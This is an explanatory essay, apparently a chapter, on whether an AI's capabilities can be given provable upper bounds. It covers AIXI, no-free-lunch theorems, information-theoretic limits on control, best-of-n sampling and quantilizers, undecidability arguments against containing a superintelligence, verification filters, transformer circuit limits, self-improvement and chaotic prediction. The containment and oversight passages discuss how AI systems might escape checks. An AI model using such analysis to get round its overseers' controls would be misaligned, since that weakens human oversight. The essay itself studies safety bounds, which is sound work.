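### How useful is this ceiling?

Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as an upper bound on superintelligence. In their account, increasingly powerful AIs approximate AIXI more closely but never reach it. Researchers can also approach superintelligence from below, by extrapolating from current systems, but it may turn out very different from the extrapolation.

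Computable agents can never reach AIXI's performance because AIXI is incomputable. Weighing every program correctly requires determining what each one eventually does, which no algorithm can do for all programs. AIXI also considers only computable worlds, so it cannot model itself or another AIXI as part of its surroundings. Genewein and colleagues cite recent work that extends the theory to cover such cases.

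A second objection is that the weights depend on program length, which in turn depends on the programming language, or more precisely on the reference machine that runs the program. In the example with two buttons, swapping the two weights would make the right button the better first press. The choice of language matters little for prediction, because a program of some fixed length, c bits, can translate one language into another. Changing the language therefore adds at most c bits to the length of any program and about c to the limit on mistakes.

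Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter showed in 2015 that AIXI has no such protection. They considered a reference machine on which a very short program describes a world where any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward for ever. If the routine earns a reasonably high reward, AIXI follows it and never finds out whether departing from it would have that effect. A predictor recovers from bad starting weights because the data keep coming, but an agent's caution can prevent it from getting the data it needs. Leike and Hutter also proved that any computable way of behaving comes arbitrarily close to the maximum score on some reference machine, and that an AIXI built for one machine can score close to the minimum on another.

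Özkural suggests taking the laws of physics as the reference machine. That would make the choice less arbitrary, but the score would still be an incomputable average. Genewein and colleagues note that a more specialised system may do better than AIXI on a particular set of tests.

For safety, the most important unknown is how far humans are below the maximum. Hutter doubts, but cannot rule out, that humans are already so close to it that even an AI with enormous computing power would be only somewhat more intelligent. He adds that in a society of agents near the maximum, a tiny difference in score might still decide which agents survive or gain power. Genewein and colleagues concede that it is hard to tell from the known fundamental limits whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing.

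### If all problems were equally likely

AIXI's weights favour simple worlds. David Wolpert's 1996 no-free-lunch theorem covers the case where no world is favoured. *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization* (Grigoryan, 2026) states the theorem for programs that learn to sort items into two classes. Every learning algorithm has the same expected error when averaged over all possible ways of labelling the items.

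If each of three items can have one of two labels, there are eight possible labellings. Suppose a learner is given the labels of the first two items and has to predict the third. Whatever the first two labels are, two labellings fit them, one for each possible label of the third item. Any prediction rule is right for one of these and wrong for the other, so it is right in four of the eight cases.

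Wolpert and William Macready proved a similar theorem about search in 1997. If every assignment of values to the options is equally likely, an agent can learn nothing about the untried options from the ones it has tried. No method can then do better on average than blind search, so a limit on computing steps would imply a very low limit on optimisation power. But that assumption does not hold in our world, where known methods for solving a Rubik's Cube work far better than blind search.

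Grigoryan lists several conclusions that people wrongly draw from the theorem, including that no algorithm is better than another on a specific problem and that human-level AI is impossible. The theorem does establish that a learner needs assumptions, such as a preference for simple explanations, and that it does well only where those assumptions match its surroundings.

Worst-case theorems about learning can be just as far from practice. One uses the VC dimension of a learning system, the largest number of examples the system could fit whatever their labels. A system with VC dimension d needs at least about d/ε examples to guarantee an error rate of ε. For a neural network with a billion adjustable parameters and a target of 1 per cent, this comes to around 10¹¹ examples, ignoring constant factors. Grigoryan says GPT-4 nevertheless generalises from far fewer distinct examples than its number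 of parameters would suggest, perhaps because training tends to find simple solutions. The theorem covers the hardest patterns such a network could represent, and the patterns in human language may be much easier to learn.

### The best possible algorithm

Solomonoff's bound limits the number of mistakes but doesn't account for computing time. In 1973 Leonid Levin described an algorithm, universal search, that is in one sense as fast as any algorithm can be on problems whose solutions are quick to check, such as factoring a number. It runs all possible programs side by side, giving a program of K bits about 2⁻ᴷ of the time, and checks everything they output. If some K-bit program solves the problem in t steps, Levin's search solves it in about 2ᴷ × t steps, plus the time for checking.

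The factor 2ᴷ does not depend on the size of the input, so no human or AI can find an algorithm for such a problem that beats Levin's by more than a constant factor. If P equals NP, Levin's search already finds solutions to satisfiable logical formulas in polynomial time. But the search is useless in practice because the constant is so large. For a 1,000-bit program, which is only 125 characters of text, the constant is about 10³⁰¹.

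Özkural combines this with Lloyd's estimate that the universe has performed at most 10¹²⁰ operations. Even if all of them had gone into one such search, the search would be guaranteed to find a program only if it was no longer than about 398 bits. A search can find longer programs only if it can start from something already known. Suppose that a 600-bit program consists of six 100-bit parts that an agent can test separately. Finding the parts one at a time takes about 6 × 2¹⁰⁰ tries, which a gigawatt data centre could make in 24 years if each try took one operation. Finding the whole program at once would take 2⁶⁰⁰ tries.

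Prior knowledge can thus replace an enormous amount of computation, so a measure of ability has to account for both. Sunehag (2026), in *From Grind to Grasp*, defines a system's "grasp" as the performance it can reach with each possible budget of work, given a fixed amount of outside information about the task. The definition fixes the information because a hint can replace a long calculation, as can the products of earlier work, such as a chess program's stored table of endgames. Levin's search has very little grasp and succeeds only by what Sunehag calls "grind". The Legg–Hutter score does not distinguish grasp from grind, because it does not account for how much work an agent does.

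Some problems have no fastest algorithm. In 1967 Manuel Blum constructed a problem for which every program can be beaten by a much faster one. The margin can be as large as we like. For instance, if one program takes T steps on an input, another takes at most log T steps on all but a finite number of inputs. The second program can be improved in the same way, and so on without end.

This is not unlimited progress, because the number of steps on any one input is a positive whole number and cannot keep falling for ever. Each new program must therefore start to be faster only on longer and longer inputs. Blum's problem is also artificial. Its solutions are not quick to check, so the theorem does not conflict with Levin's result. The theorem does rule out establishing an upper bound by finding the best algorithm for every task and measuring how well it performs.

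### How much control does information give?

An agent that cannot observe the system it controls usually does worse than one that can. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved a limit on how large the difference can be. They measure uncertainty about the system's state by entropy, which is k bits if the system is equally likely to be in any of 2ᵏ states and zero if its state is known.

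Open-loop control acts without looking, like a heater on a timer. Closed-loop control, or feedback, looks first, like a thermostat. The theorem is

ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I.

Here ΔH_closed is the reduction in entropy a controller achieves with feedback. ΔH_open is the largest reduction any blind action could achieve, starting from any distribution of states. I is the information the controller gathers, measured as the number of bits by which its reading reduces uncertainty about the system. Each bit of information therefore lets the controller remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

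*Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* explains that once a feedback controller has its reading, it is just a blind controller facing a narrower range of states. The reading has reduced the uncertainty by I bits on average, and the action can then reduce it by at most ΔH_open more. An observer who does not know the reading is at least as uncertain as one who does, which completes the proof that the total reduction cannot exceed I + ΔH_open.

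In Touchette and Lloyd's example, a controller can either flip a single bit or leave it alone. The bit is equally likely to start as 0 or 1. A controller that can't read the bit can't reduce its entropy, since a flipped random bit is still random. A controller that reads the bit and flips it whenever it is 1 always ends with a 0, so it uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If its sensor is right only 89 per cent of the time, it gets about half a bit of information. The final state is then 0 with probability 0.89, which leaves about half a bit of entropy. The controller has therefore removed about half a bit, the most the theorem allows with that much information.

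The Rubik's Cube is a larger example. Turning the faces rearranges the possible positions but never merges two of them, so a blind series of turns cannot reduce uncertainty about the cube's position. Any agent that reliably solves a thoroughly scrambled cube, however intelligent, must therefore take in at least 65 bits of information about it. That is only about eight characters of text, and anyone who can see the cube gets that much by looking it over. An agent that can replace the cube with a new, solved one doesn't need this information, because the replacement is a blind action that removes all the uncertainty.

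A controller needs more information when the system is chaotic, because small errors grow. If every available action doubles the uncertainty about the system's position at each step, the controller must gather at least one bit per step just to stop the uncertainty from growing.

A controller can reduce entropy and still fail at its task. For example, a machine that always sets a switch to the wrong position removes as much entropy as one that always sets it correctly. Touchette and Lloyd acknowledge that control involves more than limiting entropy, but call the ability to limit it a prerequisite. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis to a class of cost functions, which can express how bad each outcome is.

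### One bit can unlock many

In 2023 John Wentworth, a researcher on the theory of agents, asked how many bits of optimisation an agent can gain from one bit of observation, and conjectured that the answer was one. To make this precise, he imagined giving the agent a random goal and letting it steer the outcome. The number of bits of optimisation is how much an onlooker could learn about the goal from the outcome alone.

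The conjecture turned out to be false. Suppose a 50-bit password protects a memory of a million bits. An agent that knows the password can set the memory however it likes, which counts as a million bits of optimisation. An agent that has to guess has a 1 in 2⁵⁰ chance of success, so it averages about a billionth of a bit. So observing 50 bits adds nearly a million bits of optimisation. In a less extreme example, a memory accepts either only odd numbers or only even numbers, and an agent that learns which can convey about twice as much as one that doesn't.

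There is still a limit, because a blind agent can always guess the observation. If the observation has 2ⁿ equally likely values, the guess is right once in 2ⁿ times, so the blind agent gets at least 1/2ⁿ as many bits as an agent that can see, minus at most one bit. The subtraction is needed because the onlooker cannot tell whether the guess was right. So an agent with B bits of optimisation when blind can have at most 2ⁿ × (B + 1) bits after observing n bits. For a 50-bit password, the multiplier 2ⁿ is about 10¹⁵.

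The password example is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's theorem. Their ΔH_open allows for any starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. A blind agent that happened to use that password could set the whole memory, so ΔH_open is already about a million bits. The theorem therefore holds for the locked memory, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how much knowing the password helps.

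Real safes, bank accounts and weapons work much like the locked memory, because people built them so that a short code controls something large. So limiting how many bits an AI can observe would not guarantee a low upper bound on what it can do.

### Ceilings set by design

Engineers can also create a ceiling by restricting how an AI makes choices. A common method with language models is best-of-n sampling, where the model produces n answers and a scoring program picks the highest-scoring one. The usual measure of how far this shifts the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which the method changes each answer's probability, weighted by how often the method now produces that answer. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, about 1.44 bits.

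For best-of-n sampling the divergence has a simple formula. Give each answer a rank u between 0 and 1, according to the fraction of the model's answers that score lower. The best of n answers ranks below u only if all n of them do, which has probability uⁿ. The probability density of the best answer is therefore n·uⁿ⁻¹, compared with 1 for an ordinary answer. Averaging the logarithm of this density gives

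log n − (n − 1)/n nats.

That is 0.19 nats for two samples, 5.9 for a thousand and 12.8 for a million. The divergence may be lower if answers can tie. Going from a thousand samples to a million thus adds only about 7 nats, or 10 bits.

A simpler limit may be more useful for safety. Best-of-n sampling can make any kind of answer at most n times as likely, because it can only select that kind of answer if at least one appears among the n samples. If the model proposes a dangerous plan once in a billion answers, the highest-scoring of a thousand answers will be such a plan at most once in a million times, even if the scoring program prefers dangerous plans.

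Jessica Taylor proposed a related design, the quantilizer, in 2016. It starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as the actions a human might take. It ranks these actions by expected usefulness and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the base distribution. So for any measure of harm that is never negative, even one the designer doesn't know, the expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. If a typical human action does $100 of expected damage and q is 1 per cent, the quantilizer's expected damage is at most $10,000.

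These upper bounds have short proofs and hold however intelligent the AI is, but they are relative to a starting point. A thousand samples from a cautious clerk's plans involve the same number of nats as a thousand from a superintelligence's plans, but the results could be very different. Repetition also weakens the guarantee. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes 20 choices in a row and the damage depends on the whole sequence, the multiplier can reach 10²⁰. The bounds apply only to systems whose makers adopt the design and keep to it.

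### The speed limit on evolution

Biologists have debated a similar ceiling for natural selection, which optimises organisms without intelligence. A simple argument for a speed of about one bit per generation is that if half the offspring survive to breed, selection keeps the better half of the possibilities. In 1995 Robert Worden derived a speed limit of typically a few bits per generation for a whole species, and much less than one bit for any single feature, such as the brain.

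The physicist David MacKay showed in his 2003 textbook on information theory that how fast a species can gain fitness depends on how its members reproduce. In his model, a genome has G places, each of which holds either a good or a bad version of a gene. An organism's fitness is the number of good ones, and the fitter half of each generation survives. If offspring are copies of one parent with a few random mutations, the species gains at most about one good gene per generation. If offspring mix the genes of two parents, the gain can be on the order of √G.

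In a large population where each genome has 10,000 places and half the genes are good on average, the number of good genes varies between individuals with a standard deviation of 50. If the fitter half survive, they have about 40 more good genes than the average. Mating shuffles the survivors' genes into new combinations, some better than any that existed before, which leaves plenty of variation for the next round of selection. After a few hundred generations, nearly all 10,000 genes are good. Without selection, such a genome would have a probability of about 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so selection has gained dozens of bits per generation on average. This calculation assumes that each gene contributes separately to fitness. If genes worked only in particular combinations, shuffling could also break up good combinations.

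Michal Hledík, Nick Barton and Gašper Tkačik published a more general bound in 2022. They measure information by how far selection has moved the frequencies of genes in a population from what chance alone would produce. A population can accumulate this information at a rate of at most its size multiplied by the cost of selection, which reflects how much individuals differ in fitness. The bound holds for any pattern of selection, mutation and recombination. In a large population it can be far above one bit per generation, because each individual's survival or death can contribute information. The one-bit argument works for a lineage that copies itself whole, but not for species that mix their genes.

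## Can a limit be proved for a particular program or AI architecture?

The upper bounds for best-of-n sampling and quantilizers have short proofs because the designers specified exactly how each system chooses. A bound on one known program should generally be easier to prove than a bound on every possible AI, since the proof can use everything we know about that program.

Sometimes it is enough to know how the program can affect the world. Suppose that an AI can only answer 20 yes-or-no questions, that the world responds predictably to the answers, and that by default somebody would answer by tossing coins. The coins would match the AI's answers once in 2²⁰ times, so the AI gets at most 20 bits of optimisation, however intelligent it is. (A single answer might still decide something enormous, as with Yudkowsky's switch.)

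Some researchers have argued that for advanced AI, even proofs about what a program will do are impossible in principle.

### The containment argument

Their argument starts from the halting problem, which is to decide whether a given program, run on a given input, ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this correctly in every case. As in the proof of the time hierarchy theorem, any checker fails on a program written to do the opposite of what the checker predicts. In 1953 Henry Rice extended the result to every non-trivial property of a program's input-output behaviour, meaning one that some programs have and others lack. No checker can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has the property. If we fix a ranking, a default and a model of the world, "never gets more than 50 bits of optimisation" is such a property.

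Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, apply this reasoning to safety. Suppose a checker could tell, for every program and input, whether running the program would harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program causes harm exactly when T stops, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument assumes that a superintelligence can run any program a general-purpose computer can, and that it can do at least one harmful thing. Alfonseca and colleagues add that, because of Rice's theorem, we may not even know when a superintelligent machine has arrived.

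The proof is valid, but it rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is always right. A more cautious checker could approve the programs it can prove harmless and block the rest. It would block some harmless programs but never let a harmful one run.

The theorem also does not prevent people from settling particular cases. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with very simple computers called Turing machines. The longest-running machine then known with five internal states that starts on a blank tape and eventually stops took 47,176,870 steps. Nobody had worked out whether about 40 other five-state machines would ever stop. In 2024 an online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled the last of these cases and published a computer-checked proof that no five-state machine runs longer and then stops. The collaborators had no general method, so they used different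 arguments for different groups of machines. Some six-state machines seem to need new mathematics.

Rice's theorem implies that, for any reliable system of axioms, there are some programs for which the property can be neither proved nor disproved. If the axioms could settle the question for every program, a checker could decide the property by searching through all possible proofs, which Rice's theorem rules out. But this is no reason to think that the question cannot be settled for a program designed to be easy to analyse.

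### Is intelligence an undecidable trait?

Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, disputes the claim about recognising intelligence. Rice's theorem covers what a program computes but not how it does so. For example, we can decide whether a Turing machine has exactly ten states by counting them. Fox imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question. Its answers might be the same as the real one's, but we would probably think it less intelligent. If intelligence depends partly on speed, and not only on input and output, Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

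Containment may be similar. A program could write a secret into its memory and erase it before producing a harmless output. Anyone watching the memory would learn the secret, even though a program that never leaked it would produce the same output.

Fox does not claim that intelligence or containment is decidable. Some properties of how programs work are also undecidable, such as having n states and stopping on every input. Whether intelligence or containment is decidable depends on how it is defined, and there is no agreed precise definition of either yet.

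Under some practical definitions, it is easy to decide whether a program is intelligent. If "intelligent" means passing a fixed exam with a time limit, we can give the program the exam. But a pass shows only that the program can do at least that well. To establish an upper bound, we would need to know that it could not do better on other questions and that it had not got any wrong on purpose.

### Programs built for checking

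Engineers can prove that certain programs behave correctly, using techniques called formal verification. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that these will help with superintelligence. The techniques work for restricted programs, such as those that schedule trains, whereas a superintelligence would run general-purpose code and take the state of the world as its input. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) accepts the undecidability result but concludes that developers should design AI for verification from the start. If every basic component has a desired property, and every permitted way of combining components preserves it, then every system built this way has the property.

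One such property is whether a program stops. An ordinary neural network always does, because it performs a fixed sequence of additions, multiplications and other simple operations. If its input is L bits long, we could in principle check its behaviour on all 2ᴸ inputs, but this is infeasible even when L is 1,000. We can sometimes prove a limit without checking any inputs. For instance, if the last step replaces any number above 1 with 1 and any number below 0 with 0, the output always lies between 0 and 1.

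Melo and colleagues generalise this to a filter, a second program that checks each output and replaces any that fails with a harmless standard reply. The combined system's output then passes the check on every input, whatever the network does. The hard part is writing the filter. One that blocks any payment above $100 is easy to write and verify, but one that blocks every plan that would eventually give an AI great power would have to predict each plan's effects on the world, and the proof would be only as reliable as those predictions.

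Guarantees proved for a network may also no longer hold when developers connect it to other components. An AI agent typically runs a language model in a loop, feeding the results of each action into the next decision. The loop may never end, even though each run of the model does, and a judge that checks each output separately may miss harm that several outputs cause together. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a set number of steps.

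### What a transformer can compute in one pass

We could also look for limits on a whole architecture instead of one program. The obvious candidate is the transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a list of numbers. The lists go through a fixed number of layers, each of which updates every token's numbers using weighted averages over other tokens. After the last layer, the model outputs one new token.

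William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022) that one such pass can solve only problems in TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. Depth is the longest chain of gates between the input and the output. The number of gates may grow polynomially with the length of the input, and each gate can have any number of inputs. Besides AND, OR and NOT, the circuits can use majority gates, which output 1 if more than half of their inputs are 1. The theorem assumes that the precision of each number in the network, measured in bits, is proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the result to precision far beyond what is practical.

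*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) outlines the proof. The main difficulty is calculating an average of n numbers, which a circuit of fixed depth can do with majority gates. Each transformer layer therefore becomes a circuit of fixed depth. The number of layers is also fixed, so stacking these circuits gives another circuit of fixed depth.

TC⁰ includes multiplication, division and sorting. Tracking a ball hidden under one of five cups through n swaps is probably outside it. The obvious method is to follow the swaps one by one. A faster method combines each pair of neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combines neighbouring rearrangements in the same way, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. The number of rounds grows with n, but a circuit of fixed depth can carry out only a fixed number. David Barrington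 showed in the 1980s that this kind of task is as hard as any in the class NC¹, so it is outside TC⁰ unless the two classes are equal.

Nobody has proved that they differ. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, it is not even known whether TC⁰ equals P. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026) notes that proving that any problem is outside TC⁰ would immediately establish a limit on transformers.

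An unconditional limit exists for a weaker model. If its precision stays at a fixed number of bits as the input grows, one pass can solve only problems solvable by fixed-depth circuits without majority gates. Mathematicians have proved that such circuits cannot determine whether most of the bits in a long string are 1s.

These theorems all concern inputs that grow without limit, but real models accept inputs only up to a maximum length. If one round of the cup problem takes a few layers, a model with 100 layers could be deep enough for a million swaps.

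### Writing out the steps

A language model can use many passes to reach an answer by writing intermediate steps, called a chain of thought. Each token it writes becomes part of the input to the next pass. For the cup problem, the model can write down the ball's position after every swap. Each pass then needs only the last position and the next swap, so 1,000 swaps take about 1,000 short steps.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how the number of steps affects what a transformer can compute. In the following table, n is the input length.

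| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | Only problems that need memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Any task like the cup problem, with a fixed number of possible states, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

To prove the last row, we need to show that the transformer can solve every problem in P and no others. It can't solve any others because each token takes a polynomial amount of work, so a polynomial number of tokens does too. To show that it can solve every problem in P, Merrill and Sabharwal make the transformer imitate a Turing machine, using one token for each of the machine's steps. Each token records what the machine writes on its tape and which way it moves. To read the tape, the transformer adds up the past moves to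 get the machine's current position, then finds the last time the machine was there and retrieves what it wrote. This construction uses a slightly idealised transformer.

Other researchers have reached parts of this result. Merrill and Sabharwal credit Feng and colleagues with showing, also in 2023, that a chain of thought lets transformers solve an arithmetic problem that they probably cannot solve without one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with T steps can imitate any circuit with T gates, where T is any polynomial in the input's length.

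These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Running the network can also be very slow. An algorithm that takes n³ steps would need a billion tokens for an input of length 1,000, which would take nearly four months at 100 tokens a second. An ordinary computer can perform a billion steps in about a second. Still, given enough steps, a transformer is no weaker than other computers, so a bound on it would have to come from a limit on how long it runs.

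### Sikka and Sikka's argument

Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations*, try to derive a much stronger limit from the number of operations a language model performs. For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, they take this number to be proportional to N² × d, whatever the input is about. They found that a small model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, always performed 109,243,372,873 operations on an input of 17 tokens. They argue that a model must fail at any task that needs more operations than it performs. Their theorem is that if a prompt contains a task of size n and complexity n³ or higher, with n smaller than N, a language model or an agent based on one "will unavoidably hallucinate in its response". They cite the time hierarchy theorem in the proof.

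The hierarchy theorem shows that, for some problems, a machine that is too slow must fail on some inputs. It does not show that the machine fails on every input, or on small ones, so it does not imply this. Multiplying two 10 × 10 matrices by the standard method takes 1,000 multiplications, far fewer than the operations in the 17-token run. The formula also leaves out most of the operations. For 17 tokens and this model's d of 3,072, N² × d is about 900,000, and the measured figure is about 120,000 times as large. Most of the operations multiply numbers by the model's 3.2 billion parameters.

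Some of Sikka and Sikka's examples can be solved with shortcuts. The number of strings of k tokens from a vocabulary of n is nᵏ, which takes at most k − 1 multiplications to compute, but they claim that a model cannot work it out because there are nᵏ strings to list. They also point out that confirming the shortest round trip through 20 cities by brute force means comparing about 10¹⁷ routes. A method from 1962 needs only about 400 million steps, and the Concorde program solved an 85,900-point version of the problem without brute force.

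They also argue that one AI agent cannot in general check another's work, because checking is often as hard as doing the task. But checking is much easier for matrix multiplication, one of their own examples. One can test whether A × B = C by choosing a random list x of 0s and 1s and comparing A × (B × x) with C × x. If C is wrong, the results differ at least half the time, so 20 rounds, each with a new x, miss an error at most about once in a million. For 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, the standard multiplication takes a billion steps and the 20 rounds take about 60 million.

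Sikka and Sikka say that intuitively they don't believe reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, escape the limit. Their first reason is that each basic operation still has the same complexity. But a model that writes more tokens performs more operations, and Merrill and Sabharwal proved that the extra steps can add up to any computation in P. Their second reason, that the token allowance is often too small, is sound. In the 17-token run, the model performed about 6.4 billion operations per token. Ignoring the extra operations that long inputs require, it would perform about 6 × 10¹⁴ operations in 100,000 tokens of reasoning, and could not complete a task that needs more.

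That limit no longer applies if the model can run other programs. Sikka and Sikka cite the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of discs between pegs, as a problem that reasoning models fail when the stack is tall. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves, too many to write out in 100,000 tokens. But a model that knows the rule for solving the puzzle can write a ten-line program that prints all the moves in seconds. Sikka and Sikka acknowledge that several language models working together can do more than one model can, and mention composite systems as a way to reduce the limitations. For an agent with access to other computers, the relevant limit is the total number of operations that all of them can perform, which is N in premise 1.

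### Programs that improve themselves

Even a correct bound on one program might no longer hold if the program can rewrite itself. Yampolskiy's *On the Limits of Recursively Self-Improving AGI* surveys arguments that recursive self-improvement, which he defines as a system getting better at getting better, has limits.

The most exact result in the survey is Matt Mahoney's, about a series of programs in which each one writes the next. To recreate the nth program, we need only the first program, the number n and an instruction to run the process for n generations. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, so the shortest description of the nth program is at most about log₂ n bits longer than that of the first, which is about 20 bits after a million generations.

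This limits information, which is not the same as ability. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and no human games, and within hours of playing against itself it was stronger than a leading chess program. By Mahoney's measure it had gained very little information, because anyone with the original code, the random numbers used in training and enough computing power could recreate the result. The bound also assumes that no information comes in from outside, but an AI that runs experiments or talks to people keeps receiving it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) describes a similar result by Hector Zenil, who argues that language models training on their own output cannot improve without bound. His conclusion also holds only if outside information runs out and the language models have no way to build symbolic models of the world.

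Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, because a self-improving program has to test its new versions. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) makes this precise by proving that no test that always finishes can accept every true improvement and reject everything else. But a program does not need to recognise every improvement. The Gödel machine, a design Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003, changes its code only when it has proved that the change will help. It misses some improvements but makes no bad changes, provided that its axioms are true. The impossibility proof also does not apply to tests that cover only a limited running time. Similarly, *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that an agent with limited resources cannot certify that it or its successor is generally intelligent, but accepts that the agent can still improve on the tasks it observes.

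Löb's theorem creates a related difficulty, because a consistent mathematical system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that required a complete proof of its successor's reliability might therefore have to reject any successor that reasoned the same way it did. However, an AI could accept a successor without a complete proof. The design in *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) needs only approximate trust in the successor over a limited time, and human programmers routinely adopt new software after testing it, without any proof.

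The survey suggests other obstacles without proving them. Small errors might build up over many generations, as harmful mutations can in living things. Improving a program's chess might make it worse at poker. An AI might be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel cannot understand a squirrel's brain. Yampolskiy also compares a program that produces more intelligence to a perpetual-motion machine. But perpetual motion is impossible because energy is conserved, and nobody has found a similar law for intelligence.

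Yampolskiy sketches a short proof that intentional self-improvement is impossible. Suppose a program cannot solve a certain problem, but rewrites itself and then solves it. The rewriting was part of the solution, so the program could solve the problem all along, which contradicts the assumption that it could not. The proof uses "can" in two senses. By the same reasoning, a person who takes a Greek course and then reads Homer could read Greek before the course. There is no contradiction if "can" covers only what the program does in its present form. If it also covers everything the program might do after rewriting itself, then no program ever gains an ability, but measuring what a program does today does not reveal its limit.

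A theorem about one pass of a transformer does not apply to a successor with a different architecture, even if the transformer wrote the successor's code. To cover every program that an AI might write, a proof would have to deal with arbitrary programs, and Rice's theorem rules out a general method of checking whether they obey the limit. Developers could instead allow only successors that come with a proof that they obey the same limit, or set a limit that applies to every successor. For example, a counter built into the hardware could stop everything on a computer after 10²⁰ operations, including any new program that the AI had started there, but it would not stop a copy running on another computer.

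## Which limits come from the world rather than from the agent's computing power?

An AI with unlimited computing power would escape most of the limits discussed so far. It could search every possible plan and solve every NP-hard problem it met. But its measurements of the world would still be imperfect, and it would still have to wait for its actions to take effect. If the best result the world allows is poor, more computation cannot improve it.

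### How small errors defeat prediction

In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. If an error of size ε grows in proportion to e^(λt), it reaches the largest tolerable error, δ, after a time of about

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε).

Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, calls T the prediction horizon and includes a constant in its formula that depends on the system. The Lyapunov exponent, λ, measures how fast errors grow. T grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision, so if errors double every day, measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about ten days.

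*You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (Heninger, 2023) applies this to a simplified pinball table with three round bumpers at the corners of a triangle. Each bumper has a radius of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them are 5 centimetres wide. The ball rolls without friction and loses no speed when it bounces.

Two possible paths for the ball start out parallel, a tiny distance d apart. They hit the first bumper at slightly different points, where its curved surface faces in different directions. The angle between those directions is at least d/R, where R is the bumper's radius. Bouncing doubles this angle, so the paths leave the bumper at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. After crossing a gap of length L, they are at least 2Ld/R apart, which for this table is 5d.

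Each bounce therefore makes the error at least five times as large, so twelve bounces multiply it by at least 5¹², or about 244 million. An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to at least 2.4 centimetres. By then, one path may hit the middle of a bumper while the other misses it. Heninger concludes that no intelligence could predict the ball's path for more than 12 bounces. By the same arithmetic, someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict about three bounces.

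Heninger treats the width of an atom as the finest precision possible, citing Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, which limits how precisely an object can have both a position and a speed. But the principle is less restrictive for heavier objects, and for an 80-gram pinball moving at one metre a second it allows an uncertainty of around 10⁻¹⁷ metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. The extra precision would add only ten predictable bounces, raising the limit to about 22. Vibrations and irregularities in the bumpers would probably ruin the prediction long before that.

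### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The best-known limit of this kind is that nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day more than about two weeks ahead. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces this limit to Jule Charney and colleagues, although people usually credit the meteorologist Edward Lorenz. Charney's group reported in 1966 that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and meteorologists extrapolated from that figure to the two-week limit.

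In 1969 Lorenz gave a reason to think that such a limit might be absolute. On the pinball table, a large enough improvement in precision always lets us predict another bounce, at least until quantum effects intervene. In the atmosphere, small eddies change faster than large weather systems, so smaller errors also grow faster. Suppose an error takes five days to spread from patterns 500 kilometres across to patterns 1,000 kilometres across, and each earlier doubling took 63 per cent as long as the next, as the standard theory of turbulence implies. The total time for the error to reach the 1,000-kilometre patterns is then 5 + 3.15 + 1.98 + ... days, which stays below 14 however small the original error was.

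Later computer experiments put the limit at about 17 days outside the tropics and more than 20 days within them. All these figures came from models of the atmosphere, and nobody had proved a limit for the atmosphere itself.

Vonich and Hakim tested the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning weather model from Google DeepMind. They took the recorded state of the atmosphere at two times on each day of 2020, ran a forecast from each one and compared the result with the weather that followed. They then worked backwards through the model to find how changing each number in the starting state would affect the error, adjusted the numbers slightly and tried again. They first matched two days of weather, then extended the period three days at a time.

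These adjustments improved all 732 forecasts. Ten days ahead, the average error fell by 86 per cent, and the smallest improvement was 77 per cent. Vonich and Hakim tuned 61 of the forecasts to match 32 days of weather. Those forecasts still had statistically detectable skill at 33 days, and they remained useful by the usual practical standard for 27.5 days. The adjustments were about as large as the typical errors in records of the atmosphere.

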